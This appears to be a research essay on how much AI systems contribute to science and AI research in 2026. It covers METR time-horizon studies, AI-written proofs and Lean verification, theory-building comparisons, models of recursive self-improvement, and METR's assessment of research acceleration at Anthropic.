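METR found a similar weakness on a research task with a clear score. In the NanoGPT speedrun, volunteers compete to train a small language model as quickly as possible, and they have cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two. METR estimated that each further 1% improvement takes people about 16 hours, or $2,500 of labour. It then gave six AI models up to $10,000 per run to improve on a recent record. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, GPT-5.5 gained about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5%, while GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 made no real progress. METR calculated that, even compared with the best model, people become the cheaper way to make progress once the budget exceeds $3,300, or about 22 hours of human work. Results on this task are easy to check by timing the training run, so the obstacle was a shortage of good ideas.

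METR's November update includes tasks with no such score. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new tests for AI, and its staff considered none of the tests useful. Models also did worse than people at rating philosophical arguments. Designing tests is part of METR's own research, so this is fairly direct evidence that AI with a week-long horizon on software can still fall short of a researcher.

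### From tests to real work

Even in ordinary programming, code that passes the tests isn't always good enough to accept. In March 2026, METR studied SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark made of real problems from open-source software. Four maintainers of three of the projects reviewed 296 AI-written changes without knowing whether a person or an AI had written them. They would have rejected about half of the changes that passed the benchmark's automatic tests. Some of the rejected changes were badly written, some broke other code and some didn't fix the original problem.

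Reviewers can be arbitrary, so METR also gave the maintainers 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these. After METR adjusted the AI results for this, the maintainers' acceptance rate was still 24 percentage points below the rate at which AI passed the tests.

The models had only one attempt, while a human programmer would normally revise the work after a review. METR thinks better instructions could fix many of the faults. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025. Acceptance by maintainers seemed to improve more slowly than test scores, but the difference was no longer statistically significant when METR included only models that were the best at their release. The study is therefore good evidence that test scores overstate usefulness, but weak evidence that the gap is growing.

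OpenAI's *Research acceleration* measures how well AI does the work that OpenAI's researchers need. From March to October 2026, AI's success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. By October, AI did better on the longer tasks than it had on the shorter ones in March, so its horizon at that level of success had more than doubled in seven months. Fitting METR's curve to the four figures gives a 50% horizon of roughly 50 minutes in March and a little over two hours in October. That is one doubling every five months, not far from METR's trend.

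Familiarity with the code could alone explain most of the gap between two hours and a working week. OpenAI's estimates are presumably for people who know its code, while METR's are for newcomers, and METR's contractors took up to 18 times as long as its staff.

Naam draws a more pessimistic conclusion from the length of tasks that AI completes 80% of the time. He puts this 80% horizon at about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting OpenAI's figure for impossible tasks and faulty tools. Estimates from the ECI were 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. He also found that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend predicts. If it doubled every four months from 16 minutes, it would reach a working month in late 2029 and a working year in early 2031. If it doubled every seven months, it would reach them in early 2032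 and spring 2034.

An 80% horizon is the right standard for work that nobody can check, though it is demanding when someone can. An agent's success also depends on the kind of task as well as its length. OpenAI's agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that run its models. A single horizon does not show that difference, and a research project usually includes both kinds of work.

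### Whether a project is more than its tasks

Steve Newman, a software engineer, doubts that horizons can be extended to large projects at all. In Second Thoughts' *A Project Is Not a Bundle of Tasks*, he compares two projects of his own. He and two friends built the first version of what became Google Docs in four months, about one person-year of work. They could keep the whole system in their heads and fix problems as they arose. His next company, Scalyr, spent ten years and about 100 person-years on a system for analysing computer logs. There he had to spot patterns across months of faults and help find a new strategy when the company lost its largest customer.

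Newman says the skills that were enough for the first project would have been useless for managing the second. People also learn from each task, and what they learn can eventually make them rethink the whole project. If a separate AI agent does each task and then forgets it, that learning is lost. He concludes that AI will not fully automate software engineering until it can lead projects of 100 person-years. He expected AI to reach that point in the 2030s.

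Cotra, who now works at METR, makes nearly the opposite argument. Several people can't usefully split an hour of debugging, because each step depends on the last. But a month's work divides fairly well, and teams nearly always divide a year's work. If long projects are mostly collections of shorter ones, AI that reliably completes 80-hour tasks could work on projects of any size, with some agents managing and others carrying out the pieces. Cotra doubts that this will work completely. Dividing a six-month project cleanly enough for workers who never see the whole might take two months. But AI is cheap and patient, so it can keep far more detailed records than a human team would.

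Research projects may be shorter than Newman's example suggests. One reader of his essay, who works on language models, replied that an average research project takes three to four months and that even major ones rarely take more than nine. In 2025, working from a horizon of two hours, Newman called OpenAI's goal of an automated AI researcher by March 2028 inconsistent with the trend. Starting from a working week in September 2026, a horizon that doubles every four months would reach about five working months by March 2028, longer than the reader's average project. The trend therefore no longer rules out OpenAI's goal, although it doesn't show who would choose the project.

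Newman's objection is strongest when applied to the choice of question. A team can't divide up the work on a question until someone has thought of it. Mathematicians sometimes spend a year on one conjecture before they find the idea that solves it, and Cotra herself suggests this may be a true year-long task.

### Missing skills have a history of disappearing

People who expect fast progress can answer any list of skills that AI lacks with a good point: such lists have kept getting shorter. Cotra predicted in January 2026 that the best 50% horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance that it would exceed 40 hours. A month later, METR measured 12 hours for Opus 4.6. Cotra decided that her forecast was much too low and guessed that the horizon would pass 100 hours by December. Greenblatt made the same kind of mistake when he expected a fourfold gap between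 two types of task and found a twentyfold gap.

But Cotra's correction may have gone too far. The working week in METR's November results is about 40 hours, which is at the top of her first range and less than half of her second guess. The comparison is rough because the tasks have changed since then. Still, people who respond to one underestimate by expecting ever faster progress can end up overestimating it.

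Companies train AI by trial and error on tasks that a computer can mark, so they tend to fix weaknesses on those tasks first. The skills still on the lists may therefore take AI longer to learn than the ones already removed.

Even so, judgement is improving. METR's staff rated tests designed by the best models of a year ago as "clearly below the bar", and tests designed by newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar". Two ratings are too few to calculate a doubling time. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on hard-to-check tasks to remain difficult to establish. Forecasters can estimate when AI will complete software tasks that take a person a year, but they have no comparable trend for the judgement that research needs.

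## What AI systems contribute to research now

Researchers choose a question, form a hypothesis or theory about the answer, carry out the work and check the result. Time horizons mostly measure how well AI carries out the work. It is now easier to judge how well AI does the other steps, because in the autumn of 2026 AI companies published hundreds of results on open research questions. Nearly all are in mathematics and theoretical computer science, where AI has advanced furthest.

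### Proving theorems

In October 2025, Kevin Weil, a manager at OpenAI, announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, whose website listed the problems as open, replied that GPT-5 had only found published solutions he had missed, according to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*. The mathematician Terence Tao thought at the time that AI would help most immediately with tedious tasks such as searching the literature.

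Ten months later, Anthropic reported a new result related to the Riemann hypothesis, an unproven conjecture from 1859 that certain zeros of the Riemann zeta function all lie on one line. Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026) report in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* that a member of Anthropic's staff with no mathematical training asked an unreleased version of Claude to "take a real stab" at the hypothesis, and left every mathematical choice to it. Claude generated more than 600 initial ideas, coordinated about 60 other agents and wrote about 31 million tokens (a token is roughly three quarters of a word). It did not prove the hypothesis, but it proved that more than 66% of the zeros lie on the line. The previous record, from 2020, was about 42%.

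In September, OpenAI published the Millennium Prize result that left Gowers gloomy. It concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids such as water and air flow. About 10,000 agents worked for 88 hours, wrote about 130 billion tokens, and produced a proof that a flow can break down, with some quantity becoming infinite, when a smooth outside force drives the fluid. The proof does not cover the version without a force, which is what most people mean by the problem.

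Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge had come close to the same result after working on it for about a year with Claude and OpenAI's Codex. The day before OpenAI's announcement, they posted similar proofs for two related systems of equations. Buckmaster says OpenAI started its run after hearing of their progress. OpenAI says its investigation ruled out any influence from his prompts. If the agents did start from a promising approach that people had found, their proof is weaker evidence that AI can find such approaches alone.

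OpenAI had begun training the model behind the proof only on 28 August, according to its *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*. On 6 October, OpenAI published 722 more manuscripts by the model. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the manuscripts fall into 372 families of related results and that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems. The average result took as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*.

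If each family answers one problem, the model solved about 9% of the problems it tried. The true rate may be higher, since OpenAI published only results it considered significant. Within a fixed budget, AI solved two of the 68 open problems in Epoch AI's FrontierMath Erdős set, or 3%. Even if AI fails on most open problems, it can still outperform the best people on them, since those people have solved none. But nobody can yet pick a famous conjecture and rely on AI to prove it.

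If the proofs are right, AI systems solved harder problems in the following weeks. In late October, OpenAI announced a disproof of the exponential time hypothesis, a standard assumption that certain logic puzzles take exponentially longer to solve as they grow. In early November, a start-up called Physical Superintelligence announced a proof of a 2009 conjecture about the limits of quantum computers. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who had jointly posed the conjecture, wrote in a blog post, *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* (2026), that open problems in his field were now "dropping like flies".

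On 23 November, Anthropic and OpenAI released different proofs of the conjecture VP ≠ VNP. The releases were about six hours apart, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Прорив після 47 років пошуків*. Leslie Valiant's 1979 conjecture compares the determinant and the permanent, two quantities calculated from a square table of numbers. Their formulas are the same, except that the determinant subtracts half of the terms that the permanent adds. For a table n numbers wide, some fixed power of n is enough steps to calculate the determinant, but Valiant conjectured that no fixed power of n is enough for the permanent.

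Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, gives the minimum number of steps that each proof establishes. For some constant c, Anthropic's is

exp(c × (log n)^(4/3)),

and OpenAI's has 5/4 in place of 4/3. Any fixed power n^k can be written as exp(k × log n). Since (log n)^(4/3) and (log n)^(5/4) both eventually outgrow k × log n, whatever k is, each proof rules out every fixed power. Both minimums are still far below the best known method, which takes about 2^n steps.

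A day later, OpenAI claimed to have found the exact limit on how fast computers can multiply two n × n matrices. The ordinary method takes about n^3 steps. Volker Strassen cut this to about n^2.81 in 1969, and by 2024 other researchers had reduced the exponent to 2.371. OpenAI's model lowered it to 2.25 in October, and the new paper argues that no method can do better. *OpenAI заявила, что нашла математический предел скорости умножения матриц* (2026) outlines the proof. If a faster method existed, it could be used to build very small networks that check several lists for repeated items. But those networks would be smaller than the minimum size mathematicians have already proved, so the faster method can't exist.

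In *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, Aaronson (2026) writes that he had never expected a lower limit above 2 to be much easier to prove than P ≠ NP, the most famous open problem in computer science. He also refers to a proof of the Riemann hypothesis itself, by Alpöge and Anthropic. If the proof is correct, AI went from proving the hypothesis for two thirds of the zeros to proving it for all of them in about three months.

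People are still proving theorems too. In the same post, Aaronson says Yupan Liu used AI to help prove a result about quantum computers that exchange only two messages. As recently as 2025, Aaronson says, it would have counted as one of the year's best results in the field, but now he had to remind himself that it had happened. People's work on well-known problems may lose most of its importance while they can still do it.

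### Checking proofs

If these proofs are correct, AI has solved problems that the best mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. Human experts can take months or years to check a major proof, so the companies rely on Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every logical step. Somebody must first translate the proof into Lean, and until this year that was slow, skilled work. Meta claimed in May to have translated 26 textbooks with AI, but the result was full of errors, according to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*.

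By September, AI could translate proofs into code well. Anthropic's agents translated the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into 13 million lines of code in 11 days, and experts accepted the result. In November, Anthropic said the same job now took 30 hours. Another company, Axiom Math, used AI to translate the classification of finite simple groups, a proof so long that nobody had fully understood it. The AI found 96 errors, all minor and correctable, in 47 published papers. AI already seems to be better than people at this kind of checking.

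However, a Lean proof establishes only the statement written in Lean, which may differ from the one in the paper. Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge and his colleagues found that OpenAI's Lean proof for Navier–Stokes does not match its written proof, as Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports. Hansen thinks the Lean version does solve the problem. OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs.

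The table shows how far several of the main claims had been checked at the time of each report.

| Claim | Check by computer | Review by people | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 66% of zeta zeros on the line | Lean proof | Reviewers examined specific gaps; a different proof gives the same figures | Gusev and Bernal Neira |
| Navier–Stokes breakdown | Lean proof that differs from the written one | Incomplete in September | Gusev and Bernal Neira, Hindustan Times |
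| Yang–Mills theory, used in particle physics, is mathematically sound | OpenAI has not released the 1,147-page proof | Five physicists are deciding what to do with it | Hindustan Times |
| VP ≠ VNP | Lean proofs from both companies | None yet for Anthropic's paper, by its own account | RBC-Ukraine |
| Matrix multiplication limit | Lean proof of a narrower case, without division | None announced by 25 November | *OpenAI заявила, что нашла математический предел скорости умножения матриц* |

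Anthropic's Lean proof of VP ≠ VNP has also passed three independently written checking programs, according to Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026), so a checker bug is unlikely to explain its acceptance. Dir.bg's *OpenAI твърди, че AI модели са решили трудни задачи в математиката* (2026) reports that Russell Impagliazzo, Ramamohan Paturi and Ryan Williams are to lead the review of the exponential time result. They had not given a verdict as of 7 November, according to *Exponential Time Hypothesis Disproof by AI Awaits Expert Verdict* (2026).

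The October manuscripts are less certain. About a third of the results came with Lean proofs, according to Quanta Magazine. By late November the figure in the repository was about 42% of main results, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), perhaps because OpenAI kept adding more. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts over a sign error the day after publishing them, and revised 14 others. Those 17 are 2.4% of the total, but they come from one early round of checking, so the final share will probably be higher. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told Scientific American that he expected most of the proofs to be right or fixable, and some to contain possibly serious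 errors.

Aaronson now assumes that any proof directly from OpenAI or Anthropic is correct unless he learns otherwise. That seems reasonable for a famous conjecture with a Lean proof of the right statement, but it is too generous for the hundreds of manuscripts with no Lean proof.

### Proofs that people cannot follow

A correct proof can still be of little use to other mathematicians. Melissa Lee of Monash University wrote that a senior colleague tried to read OpenAI's paper on one of his favourite problems. He found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have put it "straight into the bin" (Information Age, *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock*, 2026). Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of OpenAI's texts AI slop, but Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile noticed that the papers he looked at were better at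 citing other people's work.

In September, more than two dozen Fields medallists signed a declaration that AI companies were harming mathematics by using its problems as a benchmark. After the October release, the Association for Human Mathematics asked mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that the association called publishing more than 700 files at once a demonstration of power rather than scholarship.

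These objections show that mathematicians expect a proof to explain why something is true, so that they can use the idea elsewhere, and that many of the manuscripts don't yet explain this. They don't show that the proofs are wrong. Aaronson, who is far more enthusiastic, also thinks that people may need years to understand the solutions.

Root.cz reports that several of the November results come from the same mathematical framework, based on the geometry of tensors (arrays of numbers that generalise matrices). If AI systems can reuse one another's methods, they may not have to wait for people to understand their proofs before proving more theorems. Explaining the proofs would then help people but wouldn't be necessary for further results.

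### Choosing questions

Most of AI's best-known results answer questions that people asked long ago. For example, Valiant stated his conjecture 47 years before AI proved it. Generations of mathematicians had already picked out the questions worth answering, which helped AI with the part of research that METR and Greenblatt found hardest for it.

AI does choose smaller questions within a problem. When an Anthropic employee asked Claude to work on the Riemann hypothesis, Claude decided which partial result to prove. Several mathematicians suggested to Scientific American that OpenAI's model had also posed some of the company's 4,000 problems. They doubted that anyone at OpenAI would have thought of certain questions, which were very specific or went against what experts believed. According to Infobae, OpenAI did not answer the magazine's question about this.

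Gusev and Bernal Neira, two researchers at Purdue University, tested this ability more directly. They gave groups of ordinary coding agents a topic, which could be as broad as a whole field, and access to the literature and computing tools. They supplied no scientific ideas and told the agents only to make real, correct and useful progress and not to stop. A fresh agent reviewed every result.

Within weeks, the agents had written research notes, draft papers and formal proofs in five areas of optimisation theory and physical science. Gusev and Bernal Neira found no major scientific error in the part they checked, but they estimate that a full review would take them months. They do not claim that everything is correct or new. Some of the results came from GPT-5.6 Sol, which had been publicly available for almost two months, so those results did not depend on secret models.

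The experiment is good evidence that AI can find questions it can answer, but it is harder to say whether they were the right questions. Gusev and Bernal Neira describe much of the output as incremental, and they point out that the same is true of most scientists' work. In a stronger test, people and AI would work in the same field with the same budget, and experts who didn't know the source of the results would say which they would rather have.

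A researcher choosing a project also has to predict which ideas will work. Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested six models on this in *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*. They collected 4,760 scientific advances published between January 2024 and March 2026, mostly from leading journals and prominent AI papers. They turned each one into questions about whether it would happen, which method would achieve it and when it would appear. One question asked whether researchers would show by December 2025 that a certain kind of drug strengthens opioids' pain relief without worsening their effects on breathing, and GPT-5.4 incorrectly answered no.

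For advances made after its training data ended, GPT-5.4 picked the right method from four options 79% of the time. But it correctly answered only 49% of the yes-or-no questions about whether an advance would happen, no better than chance. When it had to propose a method itself, its proposals scored 3.3 out of 10 for similarity to the method that had worked.

The yes-or-no score may be a poor measure of foresight, though. GPT-5.4 did no better on advances made before its training data ended, some of which it had presumably read about. Many of the questions describe a real finding with one detail changed, so they may test memory for details as much as judgement about the future.

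The models also tended to predict that advances would come later than they did, by a median of six and a half months for GPT-5.4. Part of that gap is probably because the test includes only advances that had happened by March 2026, which leaves out cases where a model predicted an advance sooner than it came.

Wu and colleagues compared people with GPT-4o, a model from 2024, on 100 advances in AI research, giving both the same background evidence. People answered 73% of the yes-or-no questions correctly, and GPT-4o 53%. People also chose the right method more often, by 67% to 40%. On the full test, GPT-5.4 was much better than GPT-4o at choosing the method, so people may have lost that lead, but it was no better at the yes-or-no questions. People may also have remembered some of the advances, although the researchers told them to skip any they recognised. The study suggests that people were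 better judges than the AI of 2024, but it can't show whether they still are.

### Forming theories

The clearest comparison of people and AI at forming theories is a social science study, *Artificial intelligences and human scientists exhibit complementary strengths in theory building* (Li, Zoumpoulis and colleagues, 2026). It gave the same tasks to 13 senior researchers, 60 doctoral students and 25 language models. Participants had to predict which features of an academic paper, such as the estimated share of women among its authors, are associated with a discussion of racial or gender inequality in its title or abstract, and propose a theory to explain their predictions. The study then showed them the real pattern and let them revise the theory.

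The researchers scored each set of predictions from −1 (completely opposed to the real pattern) to 1 (a perfect match). They also scored the combined predictions of all the people and the combined predictions of all the models.

| Prediction | Average person | Average model | All people combined | All models combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racial inequality, single features | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.58 | 0.48 |
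| Gender inequality, single features | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.73 | 0.69 |
| Racial inequality, pairs of features | 0.13 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.53 |

In a fourth task, on pairs of features and gender inequality, the average person and the average model both did about as well as chance. People who had published on inequality did slightly better, scoring 0.12. The models had a large advantage only in the third task, which required searching 78 possible pairs.

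On single features, people gained more from combining their predictions because they disagreed more. Averaging cancels errors only when the errors differ. Suppose n forecasters all make errors with the same variance σ², and every pair of errors has correlation ρ. The variance of their average error is then

σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/n).

Averaging 25 forecasters reduces variance by 19% compared with one forecaster if the correlation between their errors (ρ) is 0.8, and by 58% if it is 0.4. The models' theories were very similar. When the researchers grouped all the theories by meaning, 92% to 100% of the models' theories fell into a dense central group, compared with 10% to 32% of the people's. A person whose theory is worse than every model's could therefore still improve a mixed team by making different mistakes.

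Two senior academics rated a sample of the theories without knowing who had written them, and an AI model rated them all. The academics and the AI rater both preferred the models' theories, which were two to three times as long and proposed more causes. Theories with more causal links tended to get higher ratings from the AI rater, but their predictions were no more accurate. Any field that relies on reviewers therefore faces the risk that AI may learn to write theories that seem better to reviewers but are not.

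After seeing the real pattern, the models also revised their theories 42% more than people did. But people revised more when their predictions had been further off, while the models revised by about the same amount however wrong they had been.

In these results, AI matched or beat the average researcher at one kind of theorising, which is easier than beating the best researchers. The tasks were also unusual because the real pattern consisted only of correlations, whereas a good theory in social science explains what causes what.

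### Machine learning and laboratory science

So far, AI agents seem much better at the engineering in AI research than at the research itself, though the field should suit them because they can run its experiments on a computer. Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two unpublished papers for a leading machine-learning conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the papers ended similarly.

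Two papers are a small sample, and people may judge a competing answer to their own question too harshly. Still, the result fits METR's speedrun, where AI had few good ideas.

Agents do better when they have a specific fault to fix. Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues reported in August 2026 that automated researchers had mitigated ten target failures. An agent with a target failure knows what to work on and can tell when it is making progress, whereas the agents in the study by Kirgis and colleagues had to decide what would count as a convincing answer.

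AI has long been better than people at some predictions in laboratory science. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) gives the example of AlphaFold 2, which predicts a protein's shape from its chemical sequence. Its database holds predicted structures for more than 200 million proteins, far more than people could work out by experiment. But people chose the problem, and the model learned from structures that laboratories had already measured.

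King worked on two robots that went further. Adam, which studied yeast genes, formed hypotheses, chose and ran experiments to decide between them, and interpreted the data. King describes Adam as the first machine to make new scientific discoveries in this way. Its successor, Eve, screened potential drugs and used each round of results to choose which to test next. Both robots worked within narrow areas. King, who has spent decades automating science, thinks that AI can now do every part of it and that the remaining problem is to combine the parts. But he still thinks people have better practical laboratory knowledge and are better at recognising which questions matter.

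Gusev and Bernal Neira's agents also could not carry out the laboratory experiments they proposed in a sixth area, so nobody knows whether the ideas work.

A recent claim in biology shows how hard it can be to separate AI's contribution from people's. Anthropic said in September 2026 that Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system. According to The New York Times, a group in Copenhagen then said it had been studying the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude. If those findings guided Claude, it probably extended a discovery that people had already begun.

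### How much cheap checking explains

AI does best where a computer can check the answer, and the cost of research helps explain why. Suppose each attempt costs a, each check costs c and a fraction p of attempts succeed. The average cost of one correct result is

(a + c) / p.

Suppose, for illustration, that an AI attempt costs $100 and succeeds 9% of the time, the rate from OpenAI's October release. If a computer checks each attempt for $10, a correct result costs about $1,200. If an expert has to spend $2,500 of working time on each check, a correct result costs almost $29,000. With expert checking, each result would cost $2,600 even if the AI never failed.

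Reliable checks matter even more than cheap ones when most attempts fail. Suppose a reviewer accepts every correct result but also accepts a fraction f of the wrong ones. The share of accepted results that are correct is

p / (p + (1 − p) × f).

If only 9% of the papers under review are correct (p = 9%), a reviewer who accepts one in ten incorrect papers would end up with about half of the accepted papers being correct. If the reviewer accepted one in a thousand incorrect papers, 99% of the accepted papers would be correct. Lean comes close to this stricter standard as long as it checks the right statement, but human reviewers who prefer elaborate theories may not.

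But easy checking isn't enough, as AI's small gains in the speedrun show, and AI doesn't always need it. The models in the social science study matched the average researcher without being able to test their predictions first. Mathematics also has the advantage of needing no new observations. AI can reach a proof by reasoning from what people have already written, but it can't learn for certain how a new drug affects breathing by reasoning alone. In a laboratory, carrying out the work and checking the hypothesis often require the same slow experiment.

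The least demanding end point of the research window is when AI beats the best people at a given task. AI has therefore probably reached it for proving or disproving clearly stated conjectures, although it still fails at most of those it tries. It has also reached it for translating proofs into Lean and predicting protein structures. There is no good evidence that it has done so for choosing questions, explaining results or doing laboratory experiments. Machine learning research lies in between, because agents can run its experiments without a laboratory, but large experiments use expensive chips and a higher score doesn't always mean that an idea is good.

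## AI that speeds up AI research

Machine learning differs from other fields because AI that helps with the research can lead to better AI, which can then help more with the next version. Researchers call this loop recursive self-improvement. The trends in time horizons come mostly from years when people did nearly all machine learning research. If AI now does a growing share of it, capability could rise faster than those trends suggest, and the research window could close sooner even in fields where AI is little help today.

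### When the loop sustains itself

In July 2026, Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham wrote a post for METR on a paper that models whether the feedback could be strong enough for acceleration to sustain itself. The answer depends on the equation that Whitfill and colleagues used for algorithmic progress, but with research effort of every kind, R, in place of computing power for experiments:

growth rate of A ∝ R^λ / A^β,

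As before, A is algorithmic efficiency, λ measures how much extra effort helps, and β measures how much harder new ideas become to find. If the number of human researchers is fixed and nothing else changes, R stays the same while A rises, so progress gradually slows.

Now suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. If algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can do roughly twice as much AI research. R then rises in proportion to A, and the equation becomes

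growth rate of A ∝ A^(λ − β).

If λ is greater than β, each improvement raises the growth rate, and progress accelerates with no extra people or chips. For example, when λ − β is 0.15, each doubling of A takes about 90% as long as the one before. If λ is smaller than β, progress slows down.

But AI researchers also need chips for their experiments. Suppose research effort combines labour and experimental computing power, and labour has a weight of α between 0 and 1:

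R = labour^α × computing power^(1 − α).

If labour grows with A while computing power stays fixed, progress accelerates by itself only when αλ is greater than β. This is harder to meet than the condition for research that needs no experiments, which is that λ is greater than β. For example, if λ is 1.5 times β, AI research that needed no experiments would accelerate, but research with α at one half would slow down.

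Even a loop that fails this test can make progress much faster. If computing power for experiments keeps growing at a steady rate, the growth rate of A eventually settles at

1 / (1 − αλ/β)

times what it would be with a fixed human workforce. When λ equals β and α is one half, that is exactly 2. A company could therefore see its progress double because of AI and still need ever more chips to keep up the new pace. Evidence that AI has sped up research does not by itself show that the acceleration will continue.

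### Extending the trend in uplift

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published a simpler model in August 2026 that requires none of these quantities. It covers coding and uses three numbers: how much AI speeds up programmers now, how fast that speedup is growing, and how large a speedup would amount to an automated coder. AI counts as an automated coder if a leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

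The speed-up factor is called uplift. An uplift of 1x means no help, so the model assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, put present uplift at 2x, the doubling time of uplift minus one at 5 months, and the target at 20x. Uplift minus one must then rise from 1 to 19, which takes log₂(19) = 4.25 doublings, or 21 months. The automated coder would then arrive in May 2028. With a doubling time of 3.5 months, it would arrive after 15 months, in November 2027.

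| Uplift now | Target | Wait if doubling takes 5 months | Wait if doubling takes 3.5 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2x | 20x | 33 months | 23 months |
| 2x | 20x | 21 months | 15 months |
| 2x | 32x | 25 months | 17 months |
| 4x | 20x | 13 months | 9 months |

The target uplift for an automated coder is uncertain because nobody has observed one, but it affects the forecast least. Using the 32x figure from the group's more detailed model adds only a few months. Present uplift matters more, and estimates of it vary widely.

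The doubling time is also uncertain. In Anthropic's staff surveys, uplift rose from 1.25x to 4x in seven months, so uplift minus one doubled in less than two months. The forecasters lengthened their estimate of the doubling time to about 3.5 months because Claude Mythos Preview, the model behind the 4x figure, was well above Anthropic's long-term trend. Kokotajlo chose 5 months, partly out of respect for colleagues who thought growth was slower.

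A survey of technical workers that METR (2026) published in May suggests slower growth still. Respondents thought that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026, which implies that the value added by AI doubled about every seven months. They expected a multiplier of 2.5 by March 2027, which would lengthen the doubling time to more than 20 months. However, the value of work is different from coding speed, and people often expect exponential growth to slow when it doesn't.

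This simple model leaves out the loop because its doubling time is fixed. In the group's full model, the doubling time shortens as AI takes over more tasks. But both versions of the automated coder do only programming, so a company might still need people to decide which experiments to run.

### How much AI was helping before November

Much of the disagreement about uplift comes from differing definitions. Under the strict definition in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, uplift is 4x if a company would be indifferent between keeping its AI tools and losing them but having every technical employee work four times as fast, in meetings, thinking and writing as well as coding. According to the post, it is very unlikely that Anthropic had reached 4x by that definition. *My picture of the present in AI*, an essay from just before Anthropic announced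 Mythos Preview, estimated the speed-up in research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic at 1.6x, up from 1.4x at the start of 2026.

Anthropic's own figures are much higher. In June, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that the company's engineers were each adding eight times as much code per day as before AI coding tools, though it called this "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, argued that this increase in code still implies that the average Anthropic researcher gets more than twice as much done. The gain in research is smaller than the gain in code because coding is only part of research. For example, if coding accounts for a third of research and other work doesn't speed up, then under standard economic assumptions an 8x gain in code produces an 8^(1/3) = 2x gain in research.

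Kwa's conclusion holds only if each new line of code is worth as much as an old one, and he notes that others at METR disagree with him. If the extra code were worth only three times the old output, the same calculation would give 1.4x.

Anthropic also tests how much faster each new model can make its training code run. Tom's Hardware reports that the speedup rose from about 3x in May 2025 to 52x in April 2026, but notes that nobody has audited the figures, which Anthropic published days after filing to go public. Speedups are also easy to check, so this is the kind of task that suits AI best.

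In September, Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. These figures come from ratings by Anthropic's own models. The same month, OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern", which does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. People still choose OpenAI's research priorities, and more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed human help.

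These measures show that AI is doing more of the work, but not how much sooner the next model will arrive. AI might lead a quarter of a company's projects because its labour is cheap enough to make minor projects worth running. Finding out whether research as a whole has sped up requires measuring its output.

### METR's investigation at Anthropic

Between 12 August and 29 October 2026, METR tried to assess how much AI research and development at Anthropic had accelerated. Its staff put in the equivalent of about two and a half full-time jobs, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models. METR published the results on 5 November as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

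Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of how much computing power it used for training, and data on improvements in its algorithms. METR also saw staff numbers, counts of code, internal surveys and documents on research AI had done by itself. It interviewed about 15 key staff members, though some sensitive topics were off limits. In a few cases, Anthropic withheld relevant information.

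METR measured the pace of progress with Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's Capabilities Index. It plotted each model's score against time and compared the slope before October 2025 with the slope afterwards. The later data include three unreleased models, which finished training between July and October 2026, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. The comparison gave the 1.9x figure mentioned earlier, which means Anthropic made about as much progress in one year as it had previously made in two.

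Most METR staff on the project concluded from all the evidence that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. They said they would not be surprised if the true figure was nearer 1.3x or 3x.

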